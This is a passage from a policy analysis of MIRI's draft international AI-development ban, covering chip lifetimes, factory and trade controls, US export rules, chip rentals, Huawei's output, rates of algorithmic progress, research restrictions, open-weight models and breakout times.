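If every AI chip factory closed tomorrow, the existing chips would eventually wear out. Scher and colleagues put the life cycle of an AI chip at "typically only a few years", but better chips now arrive constantly, so this figure probably reflects when owners replace their chips more than when the chips stop working.

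Owners replace older chips because newer ones use electricity more efficiently. According to Epoch AI's data, Google's TPU v4, which the company was still adding in 2023, draws 340 watts and has 14% of an H100's computing capacity. The TPU v6e, which followed in 2024, draws 380 watts and has 93%. The newer chip does about six times as much computation for the same electricity, so a company with a limited power supply gives up a lot of computation by keeping the old one.

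This reason disappears if nobody can buy new chips. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity for an H100, including its share of the building's use, costs about $1,200 a year, a small fraction of the chip's price. Owners would keep their chips running until they broke, then use the parts to repair others.

It is harder to say how soon existing chips would break, because most are so new. Only about 600,000 of the H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were more than three years old. About 4 million were not in operation, but most of these were presumably still waiting to be installed rather than worn out.

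Closing the factories would remove the world's hardware very slowly, whatever the exact failure rate. The stock would have to halve more than eleven times to fall from 40 million H100-equivalents to 16,000. This would take about 34 years if half the remaining chips failed every three years, and about 56 years if half failed every five.

Wear does more to limit a hidden stock. If a government hid 100,000 H100s and half of the remaining chips failed every three years, it would have about 10,000 left after ten years. Those could still complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 19 months. The government could also keep some chips switched off as spares, which might slow their ageing. Closing the factories therefore makes a ban somewhat safer over time, but it cannot replace the search for existing chips.

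### MIRI's rules for factories and trade

Under MIRI's draft, inspectors would follow every new AI chip through production, sale and transport until its owner installed it in a registered data centre. If inspectors could not track a factory's output, the factory would have to stop making AI chips until they could. Manufacturers would have a strong reason to cooperate, because they would lose money every day that the monitoring was not ready. A factory that closed or switched to other products would stay under supervision until inspectors had confirmed the change.

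The draft also restricts trade, with different rules for chips and for the machines that make them:

| Goods | Trade within and between member states | Trade with outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
| Equipment for making AI chips | Unanimous consent of the Executive Council | Presumption of denial |
| Other advanced chips (28 nanometres or finer) and the equipment for them | No restriction | Only with authorisation |

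The draft is stricter about chipmaking equipment than about chips because a shipment of chips adds to a country's capacity for a few years, while a factory can keep producing them for many. Scher and colleagues are particularly worried about a country that joins the agreement, builds up a chip industry while complying with it, and then withdraws.

The equipment rule covers sales within a country as well as across borders, and the Executive Council initially consists of the rule's two main sponsors, the United States and China. An American chip company would therefore need China's consent to buy a lithography machine for a factory in Arizona, and a Chinese company would need America's. If the two governments used their vetoes freely, the distribution of factories would stay as it is now, with China far behind, which Beijing may well regard as a bad deal.

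Outsiders could still use the internet to rent monitored chips located in member states, although the council could forbid this too. Scher and colleagues compare the trade rules to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members restrict sales of nuclear technology, and to CoCom, through which Western countries withheld semiconductors and other goods from the Communist bloc during the Cold War.

The council could also cap yearly production at a level that lets owners replace ageing chips and expand modestly for approved uses. This would keep a country from stockpiling chips before leaving the agreement. If the world had 40 million H100-equivalents and each lasted five years, replacement alone would take 8 million a year. That is about an eighth of what factories would otherwise make in the following year at 2.6-fold growth, but it is still enough for 500 secret projects, so inspectors would have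 to stay vigilant. The cap should count computing capacity instead of chips, because newer chips are much more powerful. The draft restricts research into faster AI chips and better ways of making them, which would help keep the cap effective.

If monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible, Scher and colleagues would consider banning new AI chips altogether. Inspectors would no longer have to follow millions of chips to their destinations, but they would still have to visit the factories to check that the plants had closed or were making only other products, such as phone chips. The ban would end most of Nvidia's business and gradually deprive everyone of existing AI as existing chips wore out. Scher and colleagues prefer monitored production because they think it is feasible and the chips have large benefits. But nobody has monitored chip production on this scale, so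 governments might reasonably want to halt production first and let each factory restart once its inspectors are in place.

### American export controls as a test

The American attempt to keep AI hardware from China is the nearest real test of denying it to a country. China never agreed to this, so the results are better evidence about countries that refuse to join an agreement than about its members. The United States also wants to stay ahead in AI, which is much easier than making sure nobody else can build AGI.

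The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department in charge of export controls, has expanded its restrictions on AI chips and chipmaking equipment since October 2022. Nvidia responded with slower chips that stayed within the limits, first the A800 and H800, and then the H20 after BIS tightened the rules. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about 960,000 H20s sold in 2024. At 15% of an H100's capacity each, these chips were equivalent to 144,000 H100s, enough for nine secret projects. Limiting the speed of each chip therefore does little to limit total computing capacity.

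The rules have also changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, and BIS formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Policy on the H200, which has the same computing speed as the H100 but more memory, changed even faster. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) gives the sequence:

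- In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved Chinese customers.
- In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to customers in the United States, and an independent laboratory had to test the chips on American soil.
- The United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to encourage the use of Chinese processors. About 600,000 H200s ended up in Hong Kong, waiting for permission to enter mainland China.
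- On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It gave no reason.

American export law treats Hong Kong as part of China, so those 600,000 chips had already passed the American controls. That is almost as many as Epoch AI's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The Chinese government was the main reason they stayed out of Chinese data centres, and it could change its policy. American policy may also change again, as CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump has suggested allowing sales of the more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years. A ban that has to last for decades would need much more stable rules.

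### Renting chips instead of buying them

Chinese companies could also avoid the controls by renting chips abroad. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes two cases, both legal at the time. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, and Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract for access to 15,000 of Nvidia's B200s through a Japanese provider.

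Tan considers INF Tech's chips far too few to train a frontier model. That is right for a company racing others, but less so for a secret project after everyone else has stopped. If a Blackwell chip counts as a little over two H100s, INF Tech had about 5,000 H100-equivalents, enough to finish a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in just over three years. The chips in Tencent's contract, about 34,000 H100-equivalents, could do it in about six months.

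In November 2026 BIS extended its controls to rented chips, with the stated aim of preventing companies from getting around the existing restrictions by using data centres in third countries (BIS 2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies with headquarters in China or other restricted countries. Total processing performance combines a chip's speed with the precision of its numbers, and 12 million units is about 758 H100s. A cluster of that size would pass MIRI's prohibition limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 15 days but would need 21 years to reach 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

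The rule counts linked data centres as one, which makes it harder to split a large order. It is less certain whether data centres that cooperate only through a customer's training software count as linked. If regulators did not treat them as linked, a Chinese company could rent just under the threshold in each of about 45 places and complete the larger run in a year, even with the efficiency loss Epoch AI expects from distributed training.

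The rule also applies to chips after delivery. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data centre may need a new authorisation if it later starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold. Exporters should obtain records of how the data centre checks its customers, and must treat a refusal to provide enough information as a warning sign. Exports to five more countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, now need licences. These changes bring American law somewhat closer to MIRI's idea of tracking each chip for its whole life.

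The same rule tightens controls at the factory. When an unapproved designer orders an advanced processor, chip factories and packaging companies must presume that it is for an AI data centre, and they have fewer ways to rebut this presumption. However, these are still private companies checking their own customers, and no international inspector verifies their counts.

The rental rule has some weaknesses. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says that BIS previously advised that export rules did not cover computing services, and that the agency supported a bill to give it this power. A company challenging the rule in court would surely cite both facts. Tan also notes that BIS has few ways to restrict rentals inside the United States, because selling chips to an American data centre is not an export. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures,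 according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

### Tracking chips and restricting machines by law

Congress may soon go further. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) describes growing support for three bills amid scrutiny of Nvidia and its customer Megaspeed, whose missing chips were discussed earlier. In early December 2026, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to include all three in the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century, though the three bills had not yet become law.

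The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. The Match Act would restrict Chinese purchases of chipmaking equipment from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. The United States would first negotiate with its allies, then impose controls outside its own territory. An earlier version would have forbidden these companies to service restricted machines already in China, but the current one only requires permission. That change is a substantial concession, because lithography machines need constant maintenance, and a ban on servicing could disable factories that export controls came too late to prevent.

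The Chip Security Act is the bill most similar to MIRI's chip tracking. It would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a mechanism that reveals diversion to countries such as China. The March 2026 version, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gave the government up to a year to impose this requirement. The mechanism could be a signal that reports a chip's location or a "periodic" inspection. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that owners could move the evidence before an inspection they expected, which is why nuclear inspectors come at short notice.

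A larger gap for a worldwide ban is that the act covers only chips in foreign countries. Most chips are in the United States, and a Chinese inspector would learn nothing about those from the act.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the act, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

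Nvidia's later conduct supports Foster's account. Eastland reports that the company will require specialised AI cloud providers outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors' locations for government audits. This is good evidence that tracking works when owners cooperate, but not that it would work against a government that wanted to deceive the software.

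Companies have also had to enforce the existing rules themselves. Tom's Hardware's *China threatens 'countermeasures' in the face of new AI GPU rental* reports that Nvidia cut off about half of its Asian buyers in July and told data-centre operators that more than half of their business must come from non-Chinese companies. A manufacturer can evidently put a lot of pressure on its customers when it wants to, but by then chips had been leaking into China for years.

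### What China makes itself

Huawei is the main Chinese supplier of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei shipped about 100,000 Ascend 910Bs and 12,500 of the faster 910Cs in each of the first three quarters of 2024. Each quarter's shipments had about as much computing power as 45,000 H100s, while Nvidia shipped nearly 800,000 H100s and H200s in the third quarter. Epoch AI warns against taking its error ranges for Huawei too literally, because it could not base them on revenue.

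Huawei's output has grown since then. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman, reports that Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators within China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. The figure warrants some caution because the column gives no source and argues against the three bills. These chips would provide about 200,000 H100-equivalents if all were 910Bs and about 440,000 if all were 910Cs, though newer models could raise the total. On these assumptions, Huawei supplied only 2 to 4% of the world's new capacity in that half-year.

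The columnist blames the controls for Huawei's growth and compares them to a 1998 law he voted for, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then developed satellites without American parts. The comparison is reasonable, since a company that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips has a reason to buy Huawei's. But Beijing has held back H200s that Washington was willing to sell, so it clearly wants a domestic industry with or without American controls.

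China has built this industry without EUV machines. SMIC, its largest contract chipmaker, uses older lithography machines and exposes the same layer several times, which is slower and wastes more chips. ASML's monopoly on EUV therefore makes advanced chips more expensive for China but does not prevent it from making them. The older machines come largely from abroad, and ASML still expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Because the controls still allow some of these sales, their results are weak evidence of what a complete embargo on equipment could achieve.

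The table compares the main ways Chinese companies have obtained AI hardware, or might soon obtain it, with the 16,000 H100s that a secret project would need.

| Route | H100-equivalents | Number of such projects |
|---|---|---|
| H20s that Nvidia sold in 2024 | 144,000 | 9 |
| Smuggling by the end of 2025 (median estimate) | 660,000 | 41 |
| H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 | 600,000 | 37 |
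| Tencent's rental contract in Japan | about 34,000 | 2 |
| Huawei's output in the first half of 2026 | 200,000 to 440,000 | 13 to 28 |

Each route is more than enough. The controls have helped the United States keep a large lead in total computing capacity, but so far they have failed to achieve MIRI's goal. They would do better by that standard if training AGI took 10²⁸ FLOP. A project would then need 320,000 H100s for a year, so it would have to gather half the smuggled chips in China, or a large part of Huawei's output, in one place.

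### Rebuilding a supply chain from nothing

Scher and colleagues think that if governments decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain, a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence. Yudkowsky estimates about a generation, but that includes recovering from a nuclear war, so a decade is probably more accurate for a country that is otherwise intact.

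China's experience does not contradict this, because when the controls began in 2022, it already had chip factories, foreign machines and experienced engineers, and it could keep buying much of what it lacked. Its progress is better evidence of what a state could do if it lost its AI chips but kept the rest of its chip industry.

Such a state could take much less than a decade. It wouldn't have to compete with Nvidia on price or efficiency, and if it cared only about one training run, it could accept a factory that wasted most of its wafers. It would also need relatively few chips. About 45,000 Ascend 910Bs have the capacity of 16,000 H100s, and Huawei was shipping that many 910Bs every six weeks in early 2024.

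The length of the delay depends on whether ordinary chip factories survive. The same factories make AI chips and phone chips, so few governments would give them up. A state that seized a surviving factory would already have the hardest part. It would still need a chip design, a supply of fast memory and a packaging plant, which might take a few years. A delay of a decade or more requires closing or closely supervising nearly all advanced chip production, which would cost far more than removing AI chips alone.

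The time needed to rebuild the supply chain also depends on how much knowledge survives. Later builders could start from old patents, manuals and surviving machines instead of having to discover what works. But much of the skill in running a chip factory comes from practice and would fade as engineers retired, so a country might find rebuilding easier five years after a shutdown than thirty. Either way, Scher and colleagues expect the effort to be long and conspicuous. A government can hide a few thousand finished chips in a warehouse, but to rebuild the industry it would have to recruit thousands of specialists and order unusual materials for years.

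## What lowers the hardware requirement over time

A hardware ban can weaken even if nobody makes another chip, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. This algorithmic progress means that a cluster far too small to train AGI today may be large enough in a few years. How long a ban can work depends on how fast this progress is, and estimates of its speed differ enormously.

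### Measuring algorithmic progress

The savings have several sources. A new architecture (the way a network's layers are built and connected) can learn more from the same text. Developers can also split a fixed budget better between model size and data, remove bad text from the data, or improve the model in later rounds of training. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data may account for most of the savings, which would make "algorithmic" a misleading name for them.

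In an early measurement from 2020, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt 15 published image-recognition models and found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, a famous network from 2012, had fallen 44-fold, halving every 16 months. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that such results depend heavily on the chosen standard of performance. Better algorithms seem to have contributed little when old methods can reach the standard with a bit more compute, but they get nearly all the credit when old methods might need an absurd amount.

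The best-known estimate for language models comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models*, which Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues published in 2024. They started from a formula for the error L that a model makes when it predicts text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. The other letters are constants. The researchers assumed that better methods make a model behave as if N and D were larger, by a factor that grows exponentially with the year of publication. They fitted this growth to models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance fell by a factor of about three each year. This estimate covers only pre-training, the first and usually largest round of training.

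*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates close to this one, with halving times of six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one is a guess by Dario Amodei and another comes from the falling price of running models, which is a different quantity.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability instead of prediction error. They combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale, then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F:

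C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from additional compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The researchers estimated k from families of models that a developer trained in the same way at different sizes, then tracked how b rose among the best models. With k = 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year (e^(0.297/0.168)). The estimate of k is weak because only three families had enough data, all from Meta's LLaMA series. One family implies an annual factor of 4, and another implies 20. The full uncertainty range for the annual factor is 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

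A more direct method gives much higher numbers. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute any model had used, by a given date, to reach each of a series of scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. For models from 2023 to 2025, the requirement falls 16-fold a year at the median score and about 60-fold in a weighted average. After also considering other evidence, the author estimates a fall of about 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

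Two models from the Chinese Qwen series show how fast the compute needed to train a model of a given capability can fall. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and did better on benchmarks, although training it took roughly 8 × 10²³ FLOP, about a tenth as much compute. MIRI's draft would have prohibited training the older model but allowed training the newer one under monitoring. Part of the saving in training depends on extra work when the model is used, since the newer model writes much more text before it answers.

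A critic in the discussion under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the method seemed unreliable because its results for individual scores range from almost no progress to a 19,000-fold fall in a year. The critic also suspected that two unusually wasteful models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the high average, but withdrew that point after the author removed both and still got 16-fold and 44-fold. Newer models may also score well partly because developers train them with the benchmarks in mind. Still, the critic agreed that threefold is too low for this kind of progress. For the following year, one of the two forecast a 20-fold fall and the other about 13-fold.

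The MIRI figure applies to catching up, which means reaching a capability someone else has already reached with more compute. This is easier than getting there first because the follower knows the goal is possible, may learn how the leader did it, and can use the leader's model to write training data. Another reader pointed out that if such copying explains the speed, the results are less worrying for governance, because somebody must first pay for the large model.

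If nobody has built AGI, a secret project has no leader to copy, so the three- to sixfold estimates seem more appropriate. Under Plan A, however, a secret project could try to imitate the expert-level AIs in the supervised data centres, and the hardware requirement might then fall as fast as the MIRI researcher's numbers suggest.

### How long a margin lasts

Suppose AGI needs M times the compute that an undetected actor can gather, and the requirement falls by a factor of r each year. The actor has enough after T years, where

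T = ln M / ln r

| Annual fall in the compute needed | Margin of 10 | Margin of 1,000 | Margin of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 6.3 years | 12.6 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 3.9 years | 7.7 years |
| 16-fold | 0.8 years | 2.5 years | 5.0 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.7 years | 3.4 years |

The smallest clusters could plausibly fall short of the compute needed for AGI by a factor of 1,000. Under MIRI's draft, anybody could own sixteen H100s without registering them, and these would take two years to do 10²⁴ FLOP. AGI might take 10²⁷ FLOP with today's methods, about twice the largest run of 2025. If progress cuts the compute needed threefold each year, the shortfall disappears in a little over six years. A hidden cluster of 16,000 H100s running for a year would fall short by a factor of only two, which the same rate of progress would make up in about eight months.

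Better searches add little time to a halt. Each tenfold cut in the hardware that an actor can hide adds 2.1 years at threefold annual progress, and less than seven months at 60-fold. Slowing progress is far more effective for a long halt. Genetically enhancing researchers might take forty years, and for a margin of 1,000 to last that long, governments would have to keep r, the annual factor of progress, below 1.19. At threefold progress, a forty-year halt would require a margin of about 10¹⁹, which no search could provide.

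The formula assumes that the actor's hardware does not improve. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the gain from Moore's law, the trend towards denser chips, at 32-fold in ten years, or about 1.4-fold a year. If a secret project could keep up with that trend, a margin of 1,000 would last 4.8 years instead of 6.3 at threefold progress a year. The formula also assumes that the requirement can keep falling. There is presumably a minimum, but it may be as low as the 10²⁴ FLOP estimated for human learning.

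Governments could preserve the margin by lowering their limits as methods improve. Scher and colleagues calculate that if methods improve threefold every year, the smallest cluster that inspectors have to monitor would also shrink threefold every year. A registration limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall to about five after one year, less than two after two years, and 0.2 after four years, about the capacity of one or two ordinary PCs. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think doing so would be undesirable even if it were possible.

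Delay before an agreement has a similar effect. MIRI published its limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in November 2025. If training methods become three times as efficient over the following year, a run of that size would match one of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP with the older methods, about as much as DeepSeek-V3 took. If the compute needed to catch up with existing models instead falls 16-fold each year, it would match a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than MIRI's draft was meant to allow. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring has to cover more hardware over time or cover a lot from the beginning.

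### Whether progress needs large machines

All these rates come from a period when researchers had more computing power every year. Under a ban they would have much less, which might slow progress a great deal.

In the comments under the forum essay *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, one participant argues that most of the algorithmic savings would never have happened if computing had not become cheaper. The participant says discoveries usually take a lot of trial and error, though published papers make them look like the result of clever thinking. Researchers who could not afford those experiments would have spent their time on small manual adjustments with no lasting value. The argument is plausible but cannot be tested directly, because it is about what would have happened if computing had stayed expensive. The same discussion includes the concession that hardware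 restrictions will not be enough in the long run.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* offers better evidence. It compares modern methods with LSTMs, the standard networks for language before transformers replaced them. For models about as weak as a transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, all the tested improvements together reduce the compute needed by a factor of only 7.9. At the scale of training in 2023, the estimated factor is about 3,360. A better balance between model size and data accounts for a factor of 3.7, and improvements that work equally well at every size account for a factor of 2.6. Dividing 3,360 by both leaves a factor of about 350 for the switch from LSTMs to transformers.

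If this is right, most of the progress came from one idea whose value grows with the size of the model. Such an idea gives small models only a modest advantage, so researchers with only small machines would benefit much less from it and might overlook it. The table of margins might then be too pessimistic. Ho and colleagues assume the same rate of progress at every scale, but acknowledge that the requirement might fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. In that case, the requirement would fall more slowly as it approached the compute a small actor has.

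However, MIRI's limits are far too high to rely on this effect. The owner of 16 H100s can do 10²² FLOP in a week without permission. That is enough for researchers to train a series of increasingly large models and see whether a new method's advantage grows with size. If the method cuts the compute needed by a factor of two in a small model and by a factor of four in one a hundred times larger, they have good reason to expect a greater saving in a big run. They could also apply for permission to train with up to 10²⁴ FLOP.

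General removal would do much more to slow research, since nobody would have a cluster of AI chips for experiments. Researchers could still develop theory and test it on ordinary computers. Nobody knows how much they would discover, but they seem unlikely to keep up a rate of threefold a year.

### Why MIRI would also restrict research

MIRI's draft also restricts research, because scarce hardware might not slow progress enough. Scher and colleagues call this controversial and normally a bad idea, but they consider it necessary because developers could still improve AI with better methods if a government limited only their compute.

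Steady progress would give inspectors some warning, because they would see the hardware requirement fall from year to year, but a sudden jump might come without any. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues credited the transformer with a 7.2-fold saving, equal to about two years of ordinary progress, while the later estimate is 350-fold at large scale. Scher and colleagues are especially concerned about innovations that get more out of inference or fine-tuning (the further training of an existing model). The limit on new training runs would do little to prevent those innovations.

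The draft covers research that advances towards superintelligence and research that would make the agreement harder to verify. The second kind would presumably include better methods for training across many scattered sites. Self-driving cars and other narrow applications would be exempt.

Satellite images and electricity records are of little use for finding a few people with a new idea, so inspectors would have to watch the researchers themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Governments would interview them, run whistleblower programmes and use their intelligence services. Interviewing 20,000 people once a year would mean about 80 interviews every working day. That is manageable, but an interview fails if the researcher lies convincingly.

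Inspectors would also examine the permitted training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would have to use methods from an approved list, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. The capability scale that Ho and colleagues built could also provide a warning. In their simulations, it detected a doubling of the speed of progress within two or three months under moderate noise. But it also raised a false alarm in 38% of the simulations in which the speed never changed, so one government could hardly accuse another on this evidence alone. None of these checks would expose a laboratory that kept its discoveries out of its declared models.

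The restrictions would also stop useful science. A method that lets a general model learn from fewer examples might help doctors who study rare diseases, but it would also lower the hardware requirement for AGI. Scher and colleagues hope the damage outside AI would be negligible, but accept that the restrictions may have to be fairly broad within the field.

Forbidden research would also be difficult to define. If better data explains most of the savings, writing good mathematics exercises or filtering out bad web pages could advance AI as much as designing a new architecture. A ban would miss much of the progress unless it covered this work, which would mean restricting some publishing and education. Research on running models more efficiently would be just as hard to classify, because it saves electricity for ordinary users but also allows a small hidden cluster to run a larger model.

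Methods other than deep learning are probably the most serious gap. The draft could extend its restrictions to any method that seems likely to lead to superintelligence, but someone has to recognise the method in time. The people best able to recognise it are those working on it, and they may not want to report themselves. The estimate of a few tens of thousands of people seems to apply to today's methods, and a wider ban might have to cover neuroscientists and mathematicians who have never trained a language model.

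Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a government could misuse the power to track researchers. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and multilateral controls, and note that the United States already restricts the publication of nuclear research. That precedent is only partly reassuring, because far more people have a peaceful use for machine learning than for bomb physics.

Even imperfect restrictions could gain a lot of time. If they slowed progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, a 1,000-fold margin would last 17 years instead of six. But a 40-year halt would require much more effective restrictions.

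### Models that already exist

Restrictions on training and research don't affect models that people have already downloaded. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the French company Mistral AI published the weights of its largest model, Mistral Large 4, on 29 October 2026. Anyone with enough hardware can therefore run it or train it further. Spider's Web's *Najpotężniejsze AI z Europy dostępne za darmo* (2026) reports that it has about 1.05 trillion parameters.

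At 8 bits, or one byte, per parameter, the model's weights take up 1,050 GB, which leaves 230 GB of MIRI's 1,280 GB memory limit for the text the model is processing. Unsloth's *Mistral Large 4*, a technical guide to running the model, recommends 1.2 TB in total, about 80 GB below the limit. One of the strongest open-weight models of autumn 2026 can therefore run on a cluster that its owner would not have to declare. At 16 bits per parameter, the weights alone would take up 2,100 GB and would not fit.

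The model needs little computation for its size because only about 52 billion of its parameters take part in each calculation. It contains 128 specialised sub-networks, called experts, and uses four of them at each step, along with one that is always active. The four keep changing, so the other parameters still have to be in memory. Memory is therefore the main obstacle to running such a model on a small cluster, which supports MIRI's decision to limit memory separately from computing speed.

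Compression weakens that limit. Unsloth reduced the model to 223 GB by storing many parameters with only one or two bits each, making it small enough for a machine with 256 GB of memory. By its own measurements, this version keeps 91% of the original's accuracy, and a 378 GB version keeps 95%. Spider's Web reports that a team at Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, ran Mistral Large 4 on a single Apple computer with 512 GB of memory. It produced about 15 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, or 1.3 million a day. A memory limit low enough to prevent this would apply to expensive desktop computers as well as AI clusters.

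Owners can also improve the model. Mistral reports that three more weeks of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error with rewards, raised the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding benchmark, from 28% to 41%. Sixteen H100s can reach MIRI's limit for such further training, 10²³ FLOP, in about 73 days, and nobody would be monitoring an unregistered cluster. However, adjusting all the parameters in the usual way takes several times as much memory as running the model, so an owner with only the 1,280 GB on those sixteen chips would probably have to train a small part of the model.

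Running a model of a given capability also takes less hardware over time. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* cites research by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the price of reaching a given level of benchmark performance fell five- to tenfold a year. After removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware, they estimated that better algorithms reduced the price about threefold a year. An unregistered cluster will therefore be able to run better models each year if developers continue to publish them, or if somebody steals one.

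### AI systems that do AI research

A model that can run on a small cluster would particularly threaten a hardware ban if it could discover better training methods. Scher and colleagues warn that AI able to automate much of AI development could find algorithms efficient enough to make up for missing hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this could happen early because research on algorithms is mostly intellectual work, and because developers can use a better algorithm in their next training run without first building a factory.

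If AI systems make this research s times as fast, the margin lasts ln M / (s × ln r) years. At threefold progress, a margin of 1,000 would last 3.1 years if research went twice as fast and 1.6 years if it went four times as fast. Research might also keep accelerating, because each improvement could produce a better AI researcher. Scher and colleagues mention independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI research will be automated range from 2028 to 2033.

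A shortage of hardware would still slow such a project. Sixteen H100s running Mistral Large 4 at 8 bits have almost no memory left for experiments, so the owner must divide their time between generating ideas and testing them. A compressed version would free some memory, but generating a thousand ideas a day helps little if the project can test only one. If the earlier argument about trial and error is right, s would be much smaller on a hidden cluster than in a large laboratory with the same AI.

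In 2025, MIRI judged that existing models were not obviously much help with superintelligence research. Mistral Large 4's results give some indication of whether this still holds for open-weight models. The model scores 19.7% on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a software project's maintainers would accept the model's changes. This was the best result among the open-weight models in Mistral's comparison, but the model still failed about four tasks in five. Human graders preferred its code to that of Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, only 22% of the time. These are Mistral's own figures, and writing code is only part of research. They suggest that a small hidden cluster with an open-weight model would still need capable human researchers, though the model could save them a good deal of work.

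The better closed models are a greater concern, and many of them run in large data centres that MIRI's draft would allow to keep operating. A secret project could rent access to a permitted model and use it to design new training methods, and checks for forbidden training would not detect this. The model's operator could block questions about AI research, but many such questions would look like ordinary ones about programming or statistics.

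It would also be hard to tell from published results when AI systems had begun to speed up research. Ho and colleagues find that frontier capabilities improved almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before, but benchmark scores alone cannot show how much of the speedup came from new methods, more compute or help from AI.

If a closed model became good enough at this work, governments could switch off the data centres that run it. That would not work for an open-weight model, because people would already have copies on clusters too small to register.

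## Enforcement, breakout and the way out

A government can break a hardware ban openly, by expelling the inspectors and starting to train on chips whose location everybody knows. Other governments would notice at once, but someone would still have to stop the project before it finished. The breakout time is how long the project needs to build the forbidden system once the government has openly abandoned the restrictions.

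### Weeks with chips, years without

If a state seized a monitored data centre with 100,000 H100s, it could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest run of 2025, in about two months. With a million H100s, the run would take about six days. If nobody had AI chips or the factories to make them, the state would first have to rebuild the industry, which Scher and colleagues think might take a decade or more. The table also includes a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, in case AGI takes twenty times as much compute.

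| Hardware at the start | Time to 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | Time to 10²⁸ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 monitored H100s | 58 days | 3.2 years |
| 1 million monitored H100s | 5.8 days | 116 days |
| No chips and no chip industry | Years of rebuilding, then the run | Years of rebuilding, then the run |

These are minimum times. The government would first have to remove any limits that inspectors had put on the links between chips, and perhaps connect data centres that had never been used together. The largest run of 2025 did not produce AGI, so the engineers would also need better methods or more compute. But a government that planned its exit could write the code and collect the data in advance without inspectors noticing. Both sponsors of MIRI's draft would have plenty of chips. If China still has about 10% of the world's stock, it has roughly 4 million H100-equivalents, enough for a run of 10²⁸ FLOP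 in a month.

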